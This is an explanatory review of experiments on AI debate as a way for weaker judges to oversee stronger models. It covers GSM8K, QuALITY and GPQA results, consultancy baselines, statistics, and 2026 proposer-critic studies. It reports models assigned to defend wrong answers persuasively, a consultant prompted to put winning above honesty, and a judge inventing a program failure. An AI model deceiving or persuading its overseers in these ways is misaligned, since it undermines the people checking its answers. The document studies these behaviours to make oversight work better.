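In the ten-benchmark trials, debate gave the judge no extra evidence, but the debaters were also no more capable than the judge. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) varied the models in both roles, using grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. These problems are self-contained, so in principle a judge can settle a dispute by checking the working.

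For each of 100 problems, the researchers generated a wrong answer with a supporting proof, so the judge had two answers to choose between. Seven models served as debaters, from the small Llama2-7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the most capable models at the time. Four models served as judges: Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers measured each judge's accuracy when it answered alone, heard from a consultant, or read a debate in which each side had a single turn.

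Debate beat consultancy only slightly and did not consistently beat the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues had found similar results the month before in a larger study of closed questions. With 100 problems, the standard error on a judge's score of about 70% is nearly five points, so the experiment could easily miss a small benefit for a particular judge. But the results make a gain as large as the 28 points from the story experiments unlikely.

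The choice of judges may also have limited the gains. GPT-4o could already solve most grade-school problems, while Llama2-7B could solve few and may not have been able to check the debaters' steps. The single turn also mattered because it gave the debaters little or no chance to point out specific mistakes in each other's working. The experiment therefore tested whether reading a case for each answer helped the judge, but barely tested the 2018 idea that an exchange of replies narrows a dispute to one checkable step.

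Panickssery and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, as Khan and colleagues had found with the stories. They ran a tournament in which every debater faced every other, and gave each an Elo rating, a chess measure that estimates a player's strength from wins and losses. On the mathematics problems, debaters with higher ratings did not make the judge more accurate.

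The rankings suggest why. Among the seven debaters, GPT-4o ranked last with both Llama judges, sixth with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, and fifth with itself as judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker mathematician, ranked first with both GPT judges, so persuading these judges required something other than mathematical ability. The rating counts wins for both right and wrong answers, so GPT-4o may have ranked low because it argued less convincingly for wrong ones. That would not make it a worse guide to the truth.

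The researchers also saw some evidence that judges preferred debaters similar to themselves. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama2-7B judge with Llama2-13B, a larger version of the same model. Both GPT judges ranked Llama2-7B last. However, Llama3-8B preferred Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT-4o preferred four other models to itself. Any such preference is unrelated to which answer is correct, so it pulls accuracy towards 50% in debates between different models.

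### The move to stories

By the time the mathematics results appeared, Khan and colleagues had moved to hidden-text questions and were advising other researchers to do the same. Hiding the story forced even the best available judge to rely on the debaters, and the debaters conceded less often. These are good reasons to develop the method on hidden-text questions, because researchers cannot compare forms of debate if none of them measurably affects the judge.

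The choice also meant that the best-known evidence came from a task on which debate was likely to work. A reader of the announcement argued that people should see the paper as finding a case where debate works, rather than as picking an interesting task and then finding that debate worked on it. The second interpretation would make debate seem much more likely to succeed on other tasks than the team's own trials suggested.

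The abstract made the broader reading easy because the version on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning, where Khan and colleagues won a best paper award in 2024, states that debate consistently helps models and people answer questions, without mentioning reading comprehension. After the reader objected, Khan and colleagues promised to add caveats, and the revised abstract limits the claim to QuALITY. The closed-question trials remained in the appendix. Later papers, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, listed the story results among the promising evidence for debate, and readers could easily miss the earlier failures.

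Later experiments tested other kinds of gap between debaters and judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) gave the debaters tools that the judge lacked, again on grade-school mathematics.

The early failures are not strong evidence against debate. Valentine said the team had spent only a few weeks on closed questions, had not trained any debaters, and still thought that better prompts or a better selection of arguments might work. The team had spent months refining the debates about stories, including seven preliminary experiments with human judges. Valentine proposed a more decisive test once OpenAI released GPT-5, in which GPT-5 would debate with GPT-4 as the judge and nothing hidden, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better alone. If GPT-4 still did no better than when it answered alone, Valentine would have less confidence in debate.

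## July 2024: weak judges on five closed tasks, compared with answering alone

### Nine tasks and four judges

In July 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a much larger test of debate on closed questions. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million model calls. Five of the datasets contain closed questions, and three include a text that the judge can't see. The ninth, MMMU, has college-level questions about images that both the debaters and the judge can see.

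In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's strongest models, argued both sides of every question. The four judges were Gemma 7B (a small model that anyone can download), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged about equally well, Gemma 7B did worse, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better. The capability gap between debater and judge was therefore wide with Gemma 7B, moderate with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and absent with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

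The debates followed the three-round format of Khan and colleagues. For each turn, the debater wrote four versions and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. On closed questions, the prompts left out any mention of quotations and told the debaters that the judge might know less than they did. Before writing in the second round, each debater had to list the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument. Before the third, it had to list the criticisms it had received and prepare a reply. The prompts thus called for the kind of exchange the 2018 theory depends on. The judge saw the arguments but not this planning, and answered without explanation.

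### What the closed questions require

The paper treats the five closed tasks as one type, but they differ in how much a judge could check from the page.

| Task | Typical question | Source of the wrong answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A grade-school word problem, with two short programs as answers | A program that gives the wrong number | The question itself |
| PrOntoQA | A set of artificial facts and rules, and a conclusion to test | The correct reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped | The question itself |
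| TruthfulQA | A question that invites a common misconception | A random false answer | Mostly recall |
| MMLU | A high-school or college exam question | A random wrong option | Recall, with some calculation |
| GPQA | A very hard question in biology, chemistry or physics | A random wrong option | Recall and long derivations |

GSM8K and PrOntoQA are self-contained, so the theory predicts that debate should help most on these tasks. In one GSM8K problem, Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge has to choose which of two short Python programs correctly calculates how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. The judge can work out that 120 pages is 15 lots of 8, which takes 300 minutes, or 5 hours, and then check which program does the same calculation.

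On both of these tasks, however, a judge answering alone could already compare two worked solutions, because the candidate answers were complete programs or complete chains of reasoning. Debate could add only commentary on those solutions. In the earlier tank example, by contrast, a judge who saw just "90 litres" and "110 litres" would learn something from each debater's working. A small gain from debate on these two tasks is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it appears.

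Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the GSM8K programs, 32 for each problem, and the researchers ran them to find one that gave the right number and one that did not. When Gemini 1.0 Pro later served as judge, it had to recognise its own mistakes.

### Results judge by judge

Each cell in this table compares the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone.

| Judge | Closed questions | Hidden-text questions |
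|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse with debate | No better with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate (p = 0.037) | Better with debate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Better with debate |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse with debate | Better with debate |

The p-values come from a paired permutation test. For each question, the test randomly swaps or keeps the judge's two results, one with debate and one alone. It repeats this 10,000 times across the whole set and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5, that happened in 3.7% of repetitions.

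Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, and concluded that debate had a small benefit or none. They set aside Gemma 7B because it was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was as capable as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than alone, which matches Khan and colleagues' results with GPT-4 in every role.

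Excluding Gemma 7B needs more justification, because debate is meant for weak judges facing strong debaters, and discarding the judges that did badly makes any method look better. But there is separate evidence that this model could not follow the debates. It failed to gain even on hidden-text questions, where it had verified quotes. When the researchers placed six worked examples before its debate transcripts, it stopped giving usable answers on three tasks, and they suspected that the longer text was the cause. Debate probably needs a judge above some minimum level of ability, so Gemma 7B's result is better evidence about that minimum than about the value of the arguments.

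Even without Gemma 7B, the effect of debate depended on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the same with much newer judges. GPT-5.2 did better with debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to do worse.

Debate beat consultancy on closed questions, which nobody had shown before on so many tasks. The consultant again defended the wrong answer half the time, so debate could win just by misleading the judge less. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, judgments were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but less accurate than when the judge answered alone.

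The prompts in the paper's appendix also differ between the two methods. The consultant's prompt includes the statement that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", and an instruction to consider why it must not concede. The debaters' prompts for closed questions contain neither. A consultant with the wrong answer may therefore have defended it more stubbornly than a debater would, which would widen debate's lead over consultancy. Any concessions by debaters would also have raised the judge's accuracy compared with answering alone. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that their models' training in honesty might have hampered the side defending the wrong answer.

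### How large a gain the study could have missed

The number of questions limits how precise these results are. If a judge is right on 70% of 128 questions, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 128), or about 8 percentage points, either side. Pooling all five closed tasks gives 640 questions and narrows the interval to about 3.6 points either side. The researchers asked most questions twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results, so the real intervals may be a little narrower.

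The judge answers the same questions with debate and alone, so only the questions it gets right one way and wrong the other affect the comparison. If debate changes whether the judge is right on 20% of questions, in either direction, the standard error of the gain over 640 questions is about √(0.2 / 640), or 1.8 percentage points. A measured gain then has to reach about 3.5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

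With those numbers, the test would detect a true gain of 5 points about 80% of the time, but a true gain of 2 points only about 20% of the time. On a single task with 128 questions, the true gain would have to be about 11 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The study was therefore large enough to show that debate on closed questions produces a much smaller gain than the 28 points Khan and colleagues found on stories. It could easily have missed an average gain of 2 or 3 points, or a gain of 8 points on one task.

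On the same assumption, GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 would correspond to a gain of just under 4 points. Even that gain may not be real, because the researchers tested four judges and each test could have produced a low p-value by chance. If debate made no difference to any of the judges and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value of 0.037 or lower would be 1 − 0.963⁴, or about 14%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard and rather strict way to allow for this, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125 for all four judges or 0.025 for the two that the researchers thought most informative. GPT-3.5's p-value is above both thresholds. The correction is somewhat too strict here, since the judges all answered the same questions and so their results are not independent. Still, one result of this strength among four judges, two of which did worse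 with debate, is weak evidence that debate helps.

Pooling the tasks can also hide opposite effects. If debate raised accuracy by 8 points on each of the two self-contained tasks and lowered it by 5 on each of the other three, the average change would be only 0.2 points. The theory predicts roughly this kind of split. The paper charts each task separately, but the significance tests cover only the pooled groups.

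### Hidden texts, and science questions with an explanation

Debate still helped three of the four judges on hidden-text questions after Kenton and colleagues changed the models and added two tasks, so Khan and colleagues' result did not depend on one company's models or one collection of stories. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it read the text itself. Kenton and colleagues concluded that even a weak judge benefits more from getting information directly than through debaters.

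One of the added tasks, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. One debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The debater assigned the wrong answer, yes, quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. It then argued that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. A judge who has the quotation can see that the conclusion doesn't follow. Without a text, the same debater could have written that the two names refer to one duct, and a judge with no knowledge of anatomy would have had nothing to check this against.

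The other added task allows the study's closest comparison of the same kind of question with and without evidence. GPQA includes a detailed expert explanation of each correct answer. In the closed version, the debaters and the judge see only the question and two answers. In the hidden-text version, which the researchers built for direct comparison with the closed one, the debaters also read the explanation and can quote from it, and software checks their quotations.

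However, the explanation not only gives the judge evidence but also shows the debaters why the correct answer is correct, which they may not have known. This matters because Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters had failed on GPQA, apparently because they lacked knowledge. The explanation is also one-sided, unlike a story, because an expert wrote it to show that one answer is right. An honest debater might need to quote only its last line. Kenton and colleagues noted that access to the explanation makes the questions much simpler.

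Better performance on the version with the explanation could come from the evidence, from better-informed debaters, or from the wrong side having nothing useful to quote. Letting the debaters read the explanation but not quote it would help separate these effects, but the main experiment had no such condition.

The comparison is also imprecise because it subtracts one gain from another, and each gain is the difference between two scores. With each score based on 128 questions and accuracy near 70%, the 95% interval on the result would extend about 16 points either side if the four scores were independent. Using the same questions for all four would narrow the interval, but only a large difference between the two versions could be clear.

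### Rounds, reasoning and stronger debaters

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, even though it removed all rebuttals. Both debaters write at the same time, so neither can respond to the other in a one-round debate, much like the double consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Kenton and colleagues called this result a mildly negative sign for debate, but thought it might change if models were trained to make better use of the later rounds.

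Choosing the best of four arguments did not help either. Kenton and colleagues considered this another mildly negative sign, because picking the most persuasive version roughly imitates training a model to persuade. Their selection method may partly explain the result. Khan and colleagues had chosen among 16 versions by measuring how strongly a model preferred each one to a dummy argument. Kenton and colleagues could not get the probabilities needed for this from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they asked it which of the four was most persuasive.

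Giving the judge six worked examples did not significantly help, and whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn made no significant difference. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, first or second, and more so in debates than under the other methods. This preference could have cancelled some of the benefit of reading the arguments. Showing every question with the answers in both orders made the scores slightly less noisy but did not remove the preference.

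Surprisingly, judges did no better when they reasoned step by step before answering, and sometimes did worse. The researchers suspected that a weak judge that works through a question itself then disregards the better reasoning in the debaters' arguments. If so, a judge can go wrong either by trusting its own poor reasoning or by accepting arguments it has not properly checked. Neither reasoning first nor seeing examples, as Khan and colleagues had recommended, consistently improved the scores here, so the simpler baseline was probably not much too easy to beat.

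To test whether better debaters lead to better judgements, the researchers ran a tournament of single-turn debates. The five entrants were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without the choice among four arguments. They fitted Elo ratings to the results of 512 pairings, spread evenly over the nine tasks, using the formula

expected win rate of i against j = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500))

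in which Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the two debaters' ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 61% of debates. They also rated each model separately for the debates in which it had the correct answer and those in which it had the wrong one.

Every debater was more persuasive when defending the correct answer, and this was especially clear on closed tasks. That supports one premise of debate, that the truth is easier to defend. But on closed tasks the debaters' ratings were close together, and the judge's accuracy varied little between them. On hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this was because judges depend more on the debaters when they cannot see the text. The gain was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found.

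Kenton and colleagues also found that the advantage of arguing for the truth increased with the debaters' skill ratings on hidden-text tasks, but not clearly on closed tasks. The long-term case for debate needs the honest side to keep its advantage as both sides improve. Kenton and colleagues' tournament is only a rough test, because it used one-turn debates and had five entrants, three of them from the Gemini family. However, Panickssery and colleagues' mathematics tournament pointed the same way.

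### Twenty-four wrong verdicts

Accuracy figures do not show whether a judge erred because the arguments were bad or because it misread good ones, so the researchers read 24 complete debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best judge, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA and twelve from TruthfulQA.

On the logic puzzles, 11 of the 12 mistakes were the judge's own errors of logic, and the other resulted from poor work by the honest debater. The honest debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge, the strongest in the study, made no use of this, even though the questions contained everything needed to check it. This is a serious problem for the 2018 account, in which debaters narrow a dispute until the judge can settle it.

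The mistakes on TruthfulQA had more varied causes:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, and the wrong side chose a reading that suited it | 6 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 |
| The judge was inattentive and considered only part of the question | 2 |
| The judge made an error of logic | 1 |
| The judge needed outside information that it could not verify | 1 |

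Only one of the 24 mistakes came directly from a missing source. This only weakly suggests that the judge's reasoning is a bigger problem on closed questions than the lack of evidence, because neither PrOntoQA nor TruthfulQA tests the effect of missing evidence well. PrOntoQA questions state all the relevant facts, and TruthfulQA is about popular misconceptions, on which a strong model often knows the truth. The analysis didn't include GPQA or MMLU, where a judge is more likely to lack a fact. It also covered only the judge that knew as much as the debaters. Gemma 7B or GPT-3.5 would probably have met more claims they couldn't check.

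The ambiguous questions limit what the scores can measure, because some of the errors counted against debate on TruthfulQA are partly errors in the questions. When a question has two reasonable readings, a debater can defend the answer marked wrong without saying anything false, and more capable debaters will be better at finding such readings.

A consultancy on TruthfulQA shows how a judge can reject a false claim without a source to check it against. The question was when an AI beat a professional at the board game Go, and the consultant had to defend 1996 instead of the correct answer, 2016. The judge, a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant mentioned Handtalk, a program from the 1990s, but named no opponent and stopped insisting on 1996. The judge took this evasion as a sign that the claim was false and chose 2016.

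The questioning worked because the consultant did not invent the missing details. A more deceptive consultant could have supplied a player, a date and a newspaper report, and the judge could not have looked them up. The consultant may have held back because it was trained to be honest, in which case the judge would lose this clue against a model that had learned to deceive. The judge may also have already known about the famous 2016 match.

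### Letting the model choose its side

An AI system in ordinary use defends its own answer, not one assigned at random, so Kenton and colleagues also tested versions in which the AI chooses its side. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly. In open debate, one debater does the same and its opponent has to defend the other answer. The original debate proposal allowed both debaters to defend the same answer.

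The researchers created these conditions without running new exchanges. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the existing consultancies in which it happened to be defending the answer it gave. For the debates, they labelled the debater defending that answer as the one that had chosen its side. The transcripts therefore show models instructed to defend an answer they also preferred. Because the debates were only relabelled, open debate has essentially the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate.

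Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the correct answer on 84% of closed questions, 88% of hidden-text questions and 71% of questions about images. In open consultancy, judges accepted its answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when its answer was right, but much more accurate when it was wrong.

Because the model was usually right, this trade-off does not necessarily improve overall accuracy. The model chose correctly on 84% of questions and incorrectly on 16%, so each point of accuracy that debate loses when the model is right must be offset by a gain of 5.25 points when it is wrong. For example, if a judge sides with the consultant 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the judge's accuracy is 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 10, or about 77%. If the same judge in a debate sides with the model 80% of the time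 when it is right and 50% when it is wrong, the judge catches far more errors, but overall accuracy falls to about 75%.

Debate would still be more useful for training in this invented example. The consultant earns the same reward for a wrong answer as for a right one, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. The debater wins 80% of the time by choosing the right answer and only 50% by choosing the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues similarly concluded from their results that open debate is less likely to reinforce a model's mistakes. This is the most encouraging finding for debate on closed questions, and it would not have been visible in a comparison of overall accuracy.

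The comparison between open consultancy and open debate has two weaknesses. The model chose wrongly on only about 100 of the 640 closed questions, so the judge's accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. These questions were also harder than average, as the researchers noted when trying to explain why judges did worse with a consultant that chose a wrong answer than with one assigned to it. A judge answering alone may also have got many of them wrong, but the comparison does not show how that judge would have done on them.

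Debate's lead over consultancy on closed questions disappeared once the consultant could choose its side, as it does in open consultancy. Open debate and open consultancy led to roughly equal accuracy with the strongest judge, and open consultancy did better with the weaker judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) later described open consultancy as the cleaner baseline because the consultant never has to defend an answer it would reject.

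The first version of these results contained an error. In an online discussion, Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, pointed out that the weaker judges were scoring lower than they would have by accepting the consultant's answer. The researchers found that their code had used the judge's preferred answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side counted as chosen. After they corrected this, the weaker judges' accuracy in open consultancy rose to roughly what Gemini 1.5 Pro scored by itself. The results for assigned sides did not change.

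Roger's comparison is demanding for any method on closed questions, because a weak judge could score 84% by accepting whatever Gemini 1.5 Pro believed. Roger had intended open consultancy to draw out what a model believes, and did not expect it to catch a model's mistakes. The researchers replied that they cared about how well the judge's feedback would work as a training signal, so they needed to know what the judge would decide. The disagreement depends on whether the stronger model is hiding the right answer or doesn't know it. Trusting a model that has learned to report its beliefs would solve the problem of hidden answers, but somebody would still have to notice the mistakes on the 16% of questions where Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong.

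### Reasons to continue

Kenton and colleagues called their findings weakly promising and gave two main reasons for remaining optimistic. First, they had not trained their models to debate, and the theory predicts accurate verdicts only after training has taught the debaters what wins. Second, the judges had probably practiced answering questions far more than comparing arguments, because developers often choose training methods by how well a model answers test questions. A little training in judging debates might remove this disadvantage.

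The second reason fits well with the logic puzzles, where the judge overlooked flaws that a debater had already pointed out. It is harder to see how practice in judging would help on recall questions. A trained judge might learn to notice evasions, as in the consultancy about Go, but it would not learn which of two melting points is correct from training on debates alone.

Another participant in the online discussion made the more basic objection that debate might appear to work and then fail with more powerful systems, so success on benchmarks could encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. This person wanted research on when debate would fail catastrophically, rather than evidence that it improves scores. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the same argument would count against most safety work in other fields, which has usually reduced risk anyway.

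DeepMind summarised the results less favourably in April 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Kenton co-authored, reports that debate without an information gap does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. The summary omits GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037, which is reasonable because that result is weak after correcting for testing four judges. The paper also cites work by Rein (2024), which had mostly negative findings when people who could not program judged debates about code.

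Shah and colleagues thought the experiments themselves were part of the problem. A small model may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and its weaknesses may not resemble those of a person supervising a much more capable system. Choosing questions is also difficult, because ordinary human feedback already works well enough on questions that are too easy, and current models cannot usefully debate ones that are too hard.

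DeepMind nevertheless planned to focus on debate more than on other ways of improving human oversight, mainly because of its theoretical properties. One unsolved problem in the theory is the obfuscated argument, a long case containing an error that the honest debater cannot locate. The honest debater can only guess which step to attack, so the dispute never narrows to a point the judge could check. On the logic puzzles, the honest debater had often found the error, and the difficulty lay with the judge. Shah and colleagues expected that model judges might need substantial extra training to reason correctly about opposing arguments.

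## Spring 2026: when a judge gains from an argument it can check

In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, overlooked flaws in logic puzzles even after a debater pointed them out. Some newer judges have since used such objections without being trained to judge. In May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported clear gains from debate for three of five pairs of models, on programming and logic problems that the debaters and the judge could all see in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added results on mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online account of the same experiments, and took a more sceptical view of what the judges were doing.

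### A proposer and a critic

A stronger model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees and why. They then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. The judge therefore rules on one answer instead of choosing between two, and neither model has to defend a position it doesn't hold.

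This format stretches the meaning of debate, because critics disagreed with the proposer in only 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the models. In most transcripts, both sides supported the same answer. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments commented online that the design sounded like "a scaffolded grader", and that research on oversight needs to test debaters who are really trying to beat each other. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial. They had chosen it partly to allow a fair comparison with open consultancy, where the model also defends its own answer.

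The team compared four formats. In the simplest, the judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution, which corresponds to answering alone in the earlier experiments. In consultancy, the proposer also defended its solution. The third format added only the critic's opening statement to the problem and solution, and the fourth was the full debate.

The programming problems were 976 contest questions from the CodeContests+ dataset, where a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The logic problems were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, and the solver must produce the exact grid that the rule gives for a new input. Both kinds of problem are self-contained, and they left more room for improvement than grade-school arithmetic had. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges, solved only 12.5% of the ARC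 puzzles by itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a debater in the debates it judged, solved 62.5%.

### Scoring a judge that says yes too often

When the proposer is usually right, a judge can score well by approving everything. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was right on about 60.8% of the ARC puzzles, so a judge that always approved its solutions would be right equally often without catching any errors. Consultancy pushes judges towards approval because they hear only the case in favour.

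The researchers therefore used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and wrong solutions and averages the two:

F1 for correct solutions = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Here a is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and d is the number of wrong ones it rejects. Its mistakes are b, the wrong solutions it approves, and c, the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1. The judge that approves everything scores 0.756 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.378.

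The same commenter pointed out that macro-F1 is also biased. Two judges who guess at random can get different scores if one approves more often than the other. Elasky and colleagues checked this for one of their programming results. Judges guessing at random with the same approval rates as the real ones would have differed by about one point on a 100-point scale. The measured difference was 14 points, so this bias explains very little of the gain.

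### Three gains in five pairings

The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
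| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points on the first three pairings. The other two showed a gain of 1.4 points and a loss of 0.2. Chance could easily have produced both changes, although the experiment could have missed a true gain of 3 to 5 points.

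The three successful pairings also gained 15 to 19 points over the judge working from the solution alone, a comparison in which debate had shown little or no benefit in 2024. Macro-F1 makes the gains look larger than accuracy would. In accuracy, debate's lead over consultancy was 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Claude. The macro-F1 gains are not directly comparable with the 28 points from the story experiments because the units differ.

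Most of the improvement over consultancy came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The larger Qwen pair's judge approved about 61% of wrong programs after a consultancy and about 33% after a debate, without rejecting correct programs more often. If a developer used these verdicts as rewards, approving a wrong solution would reinforce flawed work, while rejecting a correct one would only withhold a reward. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the solution, it instead rejected many correct ones, and the critic's opening statement raised its approval of those by 33 points.

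Part of the Qwen result came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to demand a concrete failing test before rejecting a program. The judge sometimes responded by inventing a failure. In one debate, it overruled both debaters and claimed that a correct program would overwrite the last item in a list, although a condition in the program prevented this. With a simpler prompt, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 while the debate score barely changed, which cut debate's lead to 7.3 points.

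*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. The team did not repeat the logic experiments with a simpler prompt, which might reduce the gains there too.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

The critics that helped their judges differed from those that did not in how well they checked solutions compared with the judge. Models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one, but every debater in the study had this advantage, including the two that did not help. When the critic's "agree" or "disagree" is scored as a verdict, the critic in the larger Qwen pair reached a macro-F1 of about 0.86, compared with 0.66 for its judge when the judge saw only the solution. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

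Replacing one of the judges tested this explanation more directly. The team kept the larger Qwen pair's transcripts but had Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, judge them. The new judge scored 0.801 from the solution alone, compared with the weaker judge's 0.661. After a debate it scored 0.837, almost the same as the weaker judge, so debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the lead fell to 1.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Debate had raised both judges to about the critic's own level, and the stronger judge had started closer to that level.

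### A judge that checks

The paper's second condition concerns the judge's behaviour. In the successful pairings, judges usually tested the critic's claims against the problem. In the others, they tended to summarise what the critic had said, as if it were testimony. To measure this, the team had a Claude Opus model read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the program or working out the rule again. These are the rates for verdicts that turned out to be correct:

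| Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one. The margin of error on the programming rates is roughly 10 to 13 points either way, so the drop is not sampling noise. The absolute rates are less certain because no person verified the reviewer's labels, and the reviewer came from the same model family as one of the judges it scored.

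It is also unclear how much the checking contributed to accuracy. The gpt-oss judge's checking rate was 82% in consultancy and only 31% in debate, but its macro-F1 was 0.777 in consultancy and 0.791 in debate. The critic's opinion may have made up for the lost checking, or much of the checking may never have affected the verdict.

The two conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether a judge needs to check or only needs a critic better than itself. A pairing with an excellent critic and a judge that never checked would help separate the two conditions, but the experiment did not include one. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, and five pairings are too few to rule out that some other advantage of stronger models explains the result.

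### Three nodes and a sum of three

In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that no such tree exists. A tree is a branching diagram in which every node except the root has one parent, and a node's subtree is the node and everything below it.

The total is smallest in a star, where every node except the root hangs directly from it. The root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the others contains one, so the total is 2n − 1. But the proposer's program reported that a tree was impossible only if s was below n or above the maximum. If asked for three nodes with a total of 3, it would answer "yes" and print a star, whose total is 5.

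When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only this program, it traced the three examples from the problem statement and one trivial case with two nodes. It marked each one correct and approved the program, but none of these inputs could reveal the error.

The critic argued that the lower limit was wrong because a star gives the smallest total. The judge worked out the limit for itself, traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, found that the resulting tree added up to 5, and rejected the program. The hidden tests supported this verdict: the program passed only four out of ten. Earlier in the debate, the critic had wrongly accepted a two-node tree with a total of 2 as possible. Its objection was still useful because the judge could confirm the limit without trusting the critic.

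A debate judged by gpt-oss-20B went wrong at the same point. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when its input was 0. The critic named this input but misreported what the program would print. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, and it approved the program with 99% confidence. Tracing the program's three lines would have shown that it had no such rule.

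### Checking, or taking the critic's word

In the tree debate, a stronger model found a flaw and a weaker one confirmed it, as the theory of debate predicts. But the overall scores would look much the same if the judges had copied a better-informed critic. On the successful pairings, the judges' macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's.

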